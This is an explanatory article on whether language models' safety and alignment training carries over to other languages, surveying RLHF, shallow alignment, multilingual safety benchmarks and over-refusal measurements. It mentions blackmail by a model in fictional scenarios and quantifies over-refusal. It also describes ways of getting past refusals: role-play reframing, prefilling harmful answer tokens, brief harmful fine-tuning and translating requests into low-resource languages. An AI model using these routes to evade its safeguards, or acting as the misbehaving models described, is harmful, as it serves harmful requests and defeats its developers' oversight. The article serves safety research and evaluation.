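# Language shift as a test of how deeply alignment training generalizes

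## Why a change of language tests alignment training

In AI safety research, language shift means putting a request to a language model in a language other than the one its alignment training used. Alignment training is the stage of development that makes a model helpful, honest and unwilling to cause harm. Developers do most of it in English, but people use the models in hundreds of languages. Translating a request changes nearly all of its words while keeping its meaning roughly the same, so researchers can learn something about what the training instilled by comparing a model's answers in two languages. If a model refuses to help with a burglary in both English and Bengali, it seems to respond to what the request means, but if it refuses only in English, it may have picked up a habit tied to English wording. Researchers often treat this as a question of how deep the training goes, though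 they use "deep" in several senses. They call it transfer when behavior trained in one language appears in another.

### Pretraining, preference tuning and refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text in many languages, much of it from the internet. English, Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages, with a great deal of text available for training, while Sundanese and Tibetan are low-resource ones. After pretraining, a model can write in dozens of languages, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with another question.

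Alignment training changes this. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that started the discussion about languages, went through what became the standard procedure. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. These rankings served to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a prompt x and an answer y a score r(x, y). For each pair of answers in a ranking the training minimizes

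loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where y₊ is the answer the contractor preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers to some 31,000 prompts scored highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the version that had learned from demonstrations. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

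Preference tuning is the general term for training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Many of the later experiments on language use a simpler variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model.

Nothing in the formula above refers to language. If almost every pair is in English, a model that has learned to follow instructions in any language will have almost the same loss as one that has learned to follow them only in English. Developers can't tell from the training data which model they have built, so they have to test it on instructions in other languages.

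Most developers now also train their models to refuse requests that would lead to harm. Researchers describe the result with two rates. The harmful compliance rate, often called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither rate means much without the other, since a model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but would be useless. In the longer preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model trained to refuse might over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions.

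### What InstructGPT did in other languages

An automatic language classifier labeled more than 96% of about 110,000 items in the InstructGPT data as English. The team suspected that the true share was 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. The rest was spread across at least 20 other languages, including Spanish, French, Swahili, Malayalam and Tibetan. InstructGPT still followed instructions in other languages, which GPT-3 rarely did without careful prompting.

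The published evidence for this is thin. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains examples of the effect but no measurements. One example is a prompt in French requesting a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, also in French, while InstructGPT began the story. The team picked the prompt to illustrate the behavior but did not pick among the outputs. Because the prompt explicitly requests a story in French, the example doesn't show which language the model would have used without that request. The team noticed that the model often answered in English even when the instruction was in another language. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model "sometimes follows instructions in different languages", and they took this as a sign that it had generalized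 the notion of following instructions.

Jan Leike, one of the project's two team leads, later described the result more strongly. Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed him in July 2023, when he was co-leading OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent systems. Leike recalled that the model was "really good" at following instructions in languages other than English. He also recalled an odd failure in which he would ask in German for a summary and the model would write it in English. "But we don't know why," he said of the generalization. He granted that people had intuitive reasons to expect it, since humans also generalize across languages, but he wanted to know the mechanism inside the model.

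Leike contrasted instruction following with refusal. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes, but users got around the training by reframing the request, for instance as role play. Refusal did not carry over to this new setting, though instruction following probably would have. He did not know why the two generalized differently and did not think anyone else did.

The InstructGPT team did not train the model to refuse. During training, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, and the team let the model comply with potentially harmful requests. The InstructGPT result that started the debate is therefore evidence only about helpfulness. It gives no direct evidence that a refusal learned in English will appear in German, and it gives some reason for concern. If willingness to follow instructions transfers fully but refusal transfers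 only in part, a model will be more useful to someone with a harmful request in German than it would have been with no alignment training.

The basic effect also appeared with data other than OpenAI's and in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a multilingual model on instructions in one language at a time. They found that training in many of these languages gave the model some ability to follow instructions in others.

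### Whether the result needed explaining

Leike also posted his puzzle on Twitter and said he wished someone would figure it out. His post prompted a thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, titled *Is InstructGPT Following Instructions in Other Languages Surprising?* The person who started the thread thought it was not, reasoning that "following instructions" is the natural description of the task. A model that already understands Chinese would therefore also follow instructions in Chinese, much as a system that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones. The poster contrasted this with CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent trained on levels where the coin is always in the same place could reasonably learn either to seek the coin or to go to that place. For instructions in English, the poster could see only one reasonable lesson, but acknowledged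 that this might be hindsight.

The argument draws on alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds roughly that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favors them. Part of the argument fits OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT. There, OpenAI described fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. GPT-3 could already write French, and fine-tuning mostly changed how it responded to French instructions.

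Quintin Pope, another participant in the thread, suggested that a language model might do much of its processing in language-neutral circuits, with language-specific parts that translate into and out of them. If RLHF mostly changes the neutral circuits, the translating parts would work as before and the new behavior would appear in every language. Researchers call such language-neutral representations of meaning a shared concept space. Pope noted that the circuits' language neutrality was an assumption, and a commenter asked whether anyone had established that RLHF changes abstract circuits at all. The commenter also raised mode collapse, the tendency of RLHF models to fall back on a few stock outputs, which a change confined to abstract concepts would not obviously cause. In the interview with Filan, Leike gives the example of InstructGPT, which drew on the same five or so jokes when asked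 for one.

Others objected that the natural-abstraction answer names the result without explaining it. One commenter could not derive the prediction from Wentworth's actual arguments. Olli Järviniemi pointed out that switching languages changes the encoding of the instruction, and that models must be unable to follow instructions in some encodings, so it needs explaining why German is not one of them. He withdrew most of this once he realized that the model had seen plenty of German in pretraining. Another commenter made an objection that held up better: people ten thousand years ago would not have been surprised to see lightning start a fire, but they had no idea why it did. The same commenter thought Pope's hypothesis was good, but said it raised the question of how a model comes to have language-neutral circuitry. Habryka wondered why anyone would single out this puzzle, since nobody could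 explain in that much detail how a language model counts or answers physics questions either. The opening poster endorsed that reply.

Much of the disagreement disappears once predicting the behavior is separated from explaining its mechanism. It was reasonable to predict that a model competent in German would follow German instructions, and most participants ended up agreeing on that. Leike was asking about the mechanism, and nobody in the thread claimed to have shown one.

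Even as a prediction, though, the argument from naturalness is incomplete. The opening poster saw only one way to generalize from English instructions, and the German request with the English summary shows another. English prompts in the training data almost always came with English answers, which fits both the rule "answer in the user's language" and the rule "answer in English". InstructGPT could do the task when asked in another language, but it often answered in the wrong language. Refusing harmful requests seems as natural a concept as following instructions, yet by Leike's account it did not carry over to role play. We can't tell from what seems natural which parts of a model's training will survive a change of setting, so someone has to measure it.

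### What a translated request holds fixed

Changing the language is a convenient way to measure how alignment training generalizes. The wider problem, as Leike told Filan, is that people can check only some of what a model does and need to know how it behaves in the cases they do not check. He originally planned to avoid relying on generalization beyond the training distribution because it is poorly understood in neural networks. His team then began to study it by dividing existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model gets right, and harder ones. Translation is an easy way to create a similar division. A researcher can machine-translate an English list of harmful requests into twenty languages and apply the same scoring rules to every version. Because the model has seen more text in some languages than in others, a single list lets the researcher test a range of conditions.

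Changing the language of a request alters less than other changes of setting do. Role play alters the apparent purpose of a request, so a model that complies may have misjudged what the user wants. Harder problems may exceed the abilities of the model or its graders. A request translated from English into Korean keeps much the same purpose, and any competent reader of Korean can judge the answer. Such requests are also ordinary, since somebody who writes to a chatbot in Korean is usually a Korean speaker with a question, and the developer owes that person the behavior it promised to everyone else.

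Transfer to other languages does not by itself prove a general disposition, because the training is rarely purely English. Four percent of InstructGPT's 110,000 items would be about 4,400 in other languages, and even one percent would be around a thousand. The contractors sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak, so a little of the human judgment was multilingual. The standard InstructGPT models also had ordinary pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning stage, which may have helped preserve their other languages. The InstructGPT result therefore cannot show whether instruction following would transfer from strictly English data.

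The other caution is that translation can change more than the wording of a request. *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English* (2023) distinguishes tasks whose correct output is the same in every language from tasks where it depends on the language of the input. GPT models gave fairly consistent results on arithmetic-like tasks of the first kind and struggled with the second. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors include a small example of such variation, telling them not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the American one. A question about whether an act is legal may call for different law when it is asked in Japanese. Norms differ as well, and OpenAI acknowledged that training InstructGPT to follow instructions in English biased it toward the cultural values of English speakers. Different answers in two languages may therefore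 both be correct, and giving the same answer in both may be a mistake. A model also generally understands a low-resource language less well than English, so a failure to refuse a request in Sundanese may only mean that the model did not understand it.

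## Saying what "deep" means and what each view predicts

Researchers who call alignment training shallow or deep may mean any of five things. They may mean how far into an answer the training changes the model's output, or which layers of the network produce the trained behavior. They may mean how well the behavior survives further training, or how well it survives a change of input, such as a new language. Or they may mean that the model responds to what makes a request harmful rather than only to a cue that usually accompanies harm. Training can be deep in one sense and shallow in another, so evidence about one sense does not settle the others.

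### How far into an answer the training reaches

The narrowest sense of "deep" is also the best measured. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow if it changes the pretrained model's output mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version of the same model, which had no alignment training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, depending on the phrase. Because a pretrained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, alignment training could make the model look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

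To find out whether training takes this shortcut, the team compared aligned and pretrained models token by token. They paired each harmful instruction x with a harmful answer y that another model had written, and at each position k in the answer they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(k) = Σ p_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / p_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they come apart. In both the Llama and the Gemma models it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the rest much as the pretrained model did. Its behavior followed the same pattern: as the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer,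 the harmful compliance rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal, and reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself produces, which by then rarely begins harmfully.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason for the same pattern. Suppose that after the first few tokens of a refusal, the pretrained model already gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that, at the start of alignment training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those later positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its parameters. If ε is 0.02, the bound is a fifth of C, so nearly all the learning happens at the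 opening. But in the models they measured, the later tokens had probabilities of around 0.5. At that value the bound is C itself and rules out very little, so the theorem is better at explaining why later positions learn less than at predicting how much less. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern more to the structure of the loss, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms, while late tokens receive it from few.

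A model that keeps writing a harmful answer may still represent the answer internally as harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates on one standard test from about 100% to below 10%. As a remedy, Qi and colleagues had proposed training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, but models trained this way still refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Zhang and colleagues then interrupted answers at various points, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at that marker. The classifier told harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy and still worked 2,500 tokens into an answer. The models could also use this information, which the classifier's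 accuracy alone doesn't show. In most well-aligned models, inserting the marker and letting the model continue brought refusals back more than 95% of the time.

These measurements show where the output changes, but not what triggers the change. Whether a model responds to English trigger words or to the harm itself, its response could be determined at the first token and produce the same curve. Testing in another language provides further evidence because a German refusal normally opens with different tokens from an English one, and English training never rewarded those tokens directly. If the model still refuses in German, the training must have changed more than the probability of writing "I cannot".

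### Whether reasoning makes alignment deeper

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might seem to give alignment training more opportunity to influence the answer. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policies, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train another model on the reasoning and answers, without the policies, and often use reinforcement learning afterwards.

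Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on reasoning from seven teacher models. The students learned to reason about safety but retained some of their earlier unsafe behavior. For many of the requests that a student failed, more than half of eight new answers were safe. The student's internal state was also closer to that of the original, untrained student when it gave unsafe answers than when it gave safe ones. When the researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one least like the original student, harmful compliance fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

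Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more pessimistic. They trained a classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would eventually refuse. Across four open-weight models, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. The models sometimes switched between refusing and complying as they reasoned, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. Turning reasoning on left the usual verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and it did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model.

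An early decision isn't necessarily shallow. The model has processed the whole request before it writes its first token, and an obvious request needs no deliberation, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning did not improve both error rates, which is more troubling because the team had deliberately picked harder harmful prompts. But they tested only models of moderate size, and larger ones may make better use of their reasoning. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) still describes the effect of reasoning on safety as a subject of "intense debate".

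Some researchers now use the opening tokens instead of trying to spread alignment beyond them. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin each reply with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of safe replies in conversations that build up to a harmful request rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but over-refusal on one test doubled from 10.0% to 20.4%. Their token-by-token comparison showed that the training mainly affected the short deliberation at the start. This is shallow by Qi's measure, yet the model bases its decision on a written assessment of intent.

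### Layers, further training and changed inputs

Depth in the network is different from depth in the answer. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each attention head of two models. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. The probes separated safe from unsafe material with nearly 100% accuracy in every layer, including the earliest. On a reasoning task that required telling true answers from false ones, their accuracy stayed near 50% for the first 11 layers and passed 60% only in later layers. Pathmanathan and Huang got their best results from the middle layers, but they measured how far training had moved the model's state, not whether harm was detectable. The probes' success in the earliest layers is ambiguous, since they may be picking up vocabulary there.

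Alignment can be very unstable under further training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six update steps. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, which links this instability to the token sense of shallowness. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's alignment improvements to its Claude models persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. That training was not meant to make the models harmful, so the two results reflect different tests of stability.

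Language shift and rewording are both tests that change the input. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by making simple wording changes that kept the moral content. Changing the task can have a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the misbehavior they saw in Claude 4, such as blackmail in fictional scenarios, to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the failures occurred when the model was using software tools on its own.

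Acting from reasons is the hardest sense of "deep" to measure, because a correct verdict can have many causes. Philosophers have begun to make this point. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), its researcher May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in a *Nature* paper that current tests fall short of proving moral competence. Proving it would require showing how and why a model responds to a moral scenario as it does.

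### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made a broader claim about shallowness. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, alignment mainly selects a style of answering that the pretrained model already has. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Thirteen of the training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

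Comparisons of individual tokens also support the hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared an aligned model's answers with its pretrained version's predictions at each position. On average, 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens were the pretrained model's top prediction, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic.

"Knowledge" and "format" are vague terms, and critics have exploited this. If the knowledge is already there, they argue, performance should level off after very little training, but on many tasks it keeps improving. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer with a definition. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity of the task given the model is

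C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The hypothesis then states that many tasks that are very complex without the model become simple with it. No one can compute this complexity exactly, but the length of any working program gives an upper limit. The team tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, could adapt a model to perform strongly on some of these tasks. Pretrained models could also perform strongly, but their best performance sometimes required programs of several gigabytes. Post-training shortened these programs by orders of magnitude.

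A short program can do something sophisticated. If a model already has a rich concept of cruelty, making it act on that concept may take very little information, and a list of English trigger phrases might take just as much. The hypothesis could therefore be true whether the behavior is crude or principled. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

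The hypothesis's predictions for other languages depend on what counts as a format. If the selected format is "a helpful assistant's answer", and the pretrained model represents it the same way in every language, a small amount of English training should change behavior in all the languages the model knows well. InstructGPT's behavior fits this prediction. If the format includes English phrasing, the training may instead pull other languages toward English habits, which also fits InstructGPT's English replies to German requests. *Lens* (2024) takes the second view, arguing that pretraining has already aligned most knowledge across languages but that alignment data dominated by English confines other languages to English-like formats. On either view, alignment could not bring out knowledge of a language that the model had never acquired.

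Direct multilingual evidence is less favorable, though also weak. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) concluded that the hypothesis does not generally hold for mid-sized models, because a small curated dataset did worse than a larger synthetic one. But the synthetic dataset still did better when cut to the same size, so the comparison shows more about which kind of data works better than about how much is needed.

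### Three explanations of the same refusal

Suppose a model trained in English reliably refuses to help with burglary. Explanation A is that it has learned a pattern tied to English wording, so certain words and phrasings lead to refusal. Explanation B is that training has attached a simple rule, "refuse", to the concept of burglary, which the model recognizes in any language it understands. Explanation C is that the model has acquired an abstract disposition to act on what a request means and why it matters, wherever it understands the request. It would consider who might be hurt and what the user is trying to do.

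*RAPO* (2026) proposes a way of training models to reason about safety, and its account of that reasoning illustrates B. It represents each step as a pair consisting of a concept that appears in the request and a judgment on that concept, for example that an activity is harmful. The final answer follows from the accumulated pairs. A model can form such a pair without knowing why the activity is harmful.

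The table gives each view's predictions for a model that had all its alignment training in English and behaves well in English. A culturally rephrased request refers to a harm through local customs, law or euphemism rather than a translation of the usual English phrase. A request needing judgment is one whose topic alone does not show whether helping would do harm.

| | Well-known language | Poorly known language | Culturally rephrased request | Request needing judgment |
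|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pattern tied to English wording | Refusal drops sharply, except where words resemble English ones | Refusal nearly disappears | Refusal fails if the phrasing is unfamiliar, even in English | Alarming words trigger refusal of harmless requests; mild words let harmful ones through |
| B: simple rule attached to shared concepts | Refusal is about as frequent as in English | Refusal falls as the model fails to recognize the concept | Refusal holds if the local terms evoke the trained concept, and fails if they don't | The model gives the same verdict whenever the concept appears, whatever the purpose |
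| C: abstract disposition | Refusal is about as frequent as in English | Refusal falls as the model fails to understand the request | The model responds to the harm itself, and its verdict may change where local facts differ | The model separates harmful from harmless versions by purpose and likely effect |

A and B differ most clearly in their predictions for a language the model knows well. If a model refused 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 90 of the same requests in German, A would be hard to defend. If it refused only 10 in German despite clearly understanding them, B and C would be hard to defend. Results in a language the model knows poorly are much less informative, because all three explanations predict fewer refusals there.

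Even a clear result in German can be hard to interpret, because the alignment data may not have been purely English, as with InstructGPT. A surface habit can also carry over from one language to another, so transfer alone does not prove that the model applies a rule to a concept. Different explanations may also fit different behaviors in the same model. For example, it could have a broad disposition to follow instructions and a crude rule about weapons.

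### Why B and C are hard to tell apart

B and C make the same prediction for a straightforward harmful request in any language the model understands, and most translated safety tests consist of such requests. A high refusal rate in German, Korean and Arabic is therefore strong evidence against A but barely helps to choose between a rule and a disposition. Most of the evidence on that choice comes from tests that change something other than the language.

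Hu and colleagues tried to separate them by switching off, in the model's first 11 layers, the 10% of attention heads whose probes did best on the reasoning task. Accuracy on reasoning fell to about 50%, but the probes could still separate safe from unsafe material almost perfectly, and the team reports that standard benchmarks support the same conclusion. They infer that models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful. The result suggests that recognizing harm takes little reasoning, which fits both A and B. It is weaker evidence against C, because the heads used to judge whether an answer is true may not be the ones needed to judge why an act is wrong.

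The trade-offs that Ri and colleagues found also look more like the result of following a rule than of using judgment. After one method of safety training, harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. The model seems mainly to have become quicker to refuse, because getting better at telling harmful from harmless requests should have reduced harmful compliance without raising over-refusal so much.

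The best support for C comes from training on reasons. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the model only gave advice. A rule about particular situations would have been unlikely to carry over from advising a person to acting alone with tools. But the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was 19% when the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, so the advice format alone does not explain the gain.

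Hu and colleagues gave several fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B harmful requests in multiple languages. Ordinary safety training left 50.3% of the replies harmful, while safety training with step-by-step reasoning left 7.8%. The difference fits C, but part of it came from reasoning in general, since training on reasoning without the safety examples left 30.1%. B can also explain the rest, because a model that writes out its reasoning may restate a foreign-language request in familiar terms, recognize the forbidden concept and apply the same rule.

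A better test would hold the concept fixed and vary the morally relevant facts. For example, a nurse checking a prescription and someone who has described a plan to harm a relative might both ask, in Korean, what dose of a medicine is dangerous. A rule attached to the concept of overdose would give both the same answer, whereas a disposition that responds to purpose would not. Even this test would not be decisive, because training could add an exception for nurses and a rule about stated intent. With enough exceptions, a set of rules gives the same answers as judgment on every case its developers thought of. Researchers can then separate B from C only with cases the rules don't cover, and they need to examine the model's reasons as well as its verdicts. Existing tests may not be adequate for this even in one language. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, warns that they may inadequately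 assess moral reasoning.

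## Telling refusal apart from incomprehension

A model can fail to help with a harmful request because it refuses or because it does not understand what the user wants. Researchers who count only harmful answers will score both cases as safe, while those who count only refusals may mistake incomprehension for a failure of safety training. Avoiding both mistakes takes care at every step, from choosing the prompts to scoring the replies.

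### Matching the prompts

The basic design gives a model the same requests in two languages and keeps everything else fixed, which is hard to do. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models that could fetch web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a page that would help with it, and the model decided whether to fetch the page before writing its answer. The team varied the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately, so that their effects would not be mixed together. When the request was translated, the models fetched the page for 67.4% of harmful requests, up from 46.9%. Translating only the page did not consistently make the answers more harmful. But when four commercial models had to answer in the page's language instead of English, the share of harmful answers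 rose from 50.3% to 57.4%.

The content of the prompts also has to stay the same across languages. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated 100 harmful English prompts into seven African languages, and also included a version adapted to African places and institutions. GPT-4o answered 3% of the original prompts harmfully in English and an average of 15% in the African languages. For the adapted prompts, the rates were 23% in English and 28% in the African languages. Comparing the original English prompts with the adapted African-language ones would show a gap of 25 points, but 20 of those points come from the change in content, because adapting the prompts raised the rate by that much in English alone.

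### Checking the translation

Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, and report that most multilingual safety tests start from English prompts. Translation errors can be very common. The LinguaSafe benchmark's developers found errors in 71% of their Bengali translations and 36% of their Malay ones. Language models and human editors then cut these rates to 12% and 3%.

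Harmful prompts are especially hard to translate because the translating model may have had safety training. Mustafa and Wu describe a team that tried to translate a safety test with ChatGPT, which refused to translate some of the unsafe material and altered some of the rest. Such changes can bias the result in either direction. If "forge a prescription" becomes "write a prescription", the tested model may give a harmless answer and look safe, or a careless judge may count that answer as harmful compliance. If the translation is garbled, the tested model may not refuse because the prompt no longer makes a coherent request.

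Native speakers are the best safeguard against poor translation. Akinode and colleagues hired two per language to correct machine translations. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers, so they had language models judge whether each translated request kept its meaning and harmful intent. When they kept only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check, the rise in page fetching from English to Igbo shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points. Poor translation therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

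A translation can also be accurate but unlike anything a user would write. Mustafa and Wu report that in one Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe on formal prompts gave unsafe answers much more often when the prompts were colloquial. A native speaker should therefore check that each prompt sounds natural as well as that it keeps its original meaning.

### Sorting replies into three groups

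Non-engagement is the term for an irrelevant or incoherent reply, which does no harm but is not a refusal. Once it has its own label, every reply to a harmful request falls into one of three groups, and

refusal rate + harmful compliance rate + non-engagement rate = 100%

Akinode and colleagues sorted replies this way. Averaged over their models, harmful compliance was only slightly higher in the African languages (17.2%) than in English (15.8%), but refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and non-engagement rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

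Ranking languages by harmful compliance alone can put them in the wrong order. Native speakers labeled a sample of replies from five of the models and judged 29.2% of the Swahili replies harmful, compared with 21.6% of the Amharic ones. Amharic looks safer by this measure, but the models refused 61.6% of the requests in Swahili and 15.2% in Amharic. Most of the Amharic replies (63.2%) did not engage with the request.

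A model that doesn't engage with a request may still have understood it. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't engage with 21.9% of harmful requests in English, a language it certainly understands. Some models may change the subject or give vague advice to decline a request. Nawal and colleagues faced this problem when they used a language model to sort 200 harmless answers that four small models had written in Chinese or Hindi. It classified 40.0% as real refusals and 51.5% as either unusable or declined because of language difficulties. The second figure dropped to 34.5% when the team stopped counting generic answers as failures, since a model might be generic on purpose. No human checked these labels, so the range from 34.5% to 51.5% is more informative than either number.

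### A benchmark that measures non-engagement

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes non-engagement in a much larger test. Its 5,500 cases cover ten country-language pairs: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (in Arabic). The team tested 37 models, of which 10 were frontier models and 27 were local models built for one of the nine non-English settings.

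Each country has 450 harmful prompts and 100 cultural scenarios. The harmful prompts come from 50 topics, half shared by all countries and half specific to one, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Language models drafted the material, and two native speakers per country chose the best underlying requests. The final prompts disguise these requests, and the team kept only disguises that worked on at least one of three other models. The cultural scenarios are ordinary tasks that contain a detail a local person would find offensive or risky. In one, a user in Türkiye plans to throw away bread.

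A language model, GPT-5.2, judges whether each reply to a harmful prompt gives harmful information, gives partial or indirect guidance, is specific to the country, and is relevant to the request. From these judgments it assigns one of five labels. Three count as unsafe: critical (specific to the country), direct (generic harmful information) and soft (partial guidance only). The other two are "ideal safe", for a relevant refusal, and "neutral safe", for an irrelevant or incoherent reply. With N valid replies, the rates are

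harmful compliance rate = 100 × (critical + direct + soft unsafe) / N

non-engagement rate = 100 × (neutral safe) / N

cultural sensitivity rate = 100 × (relevant replies that notice the sensitive detail) / (relevant replies)

The last formula leaves out irrelevant replies, so a model's failure to follow the scenario neither raises nor lowers its score for cultural judgment.

The frontier models almost always engaged with the harmful prompts. Among the local models, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant ones (a correlation of −0.81). Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety". They acknowledge that part of the correlation is arithmetic, since a reply cannot be both harmful and irrelevant. If every model refused equally often, the correlation would be −1 whatever the cause.

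The individual models are better evidence. Seven of the local models had a harmful compliance rate below 35%, and four of those seven gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. The table shows three of those four, followed by Sarvam-105B, which refused most of the time.

| Model | Language | Harmful compliance | Non-engagement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
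| Kumru-2B | Turkish | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 and Sarvam received the same Hindi prompts. By harmful compliance alone, Param2 looks safer, but it refused only 3.1% of them.

Other results suggest that many of these irrelevant replies come from weak ability. Local models that gave irrelevant replies to harmful prompts also tended to give them in the harmless cultural scenarios, where there was nothing to evade. CroissantLLM engaged with only a quarter of those scenarios, and both it and Kumru-2B scored near chance on a general knowledge test. CroissantLLM also has a very short context window, and the team excluded 22% of its replies to harmful prompts, mostly because the prompts did not fit.

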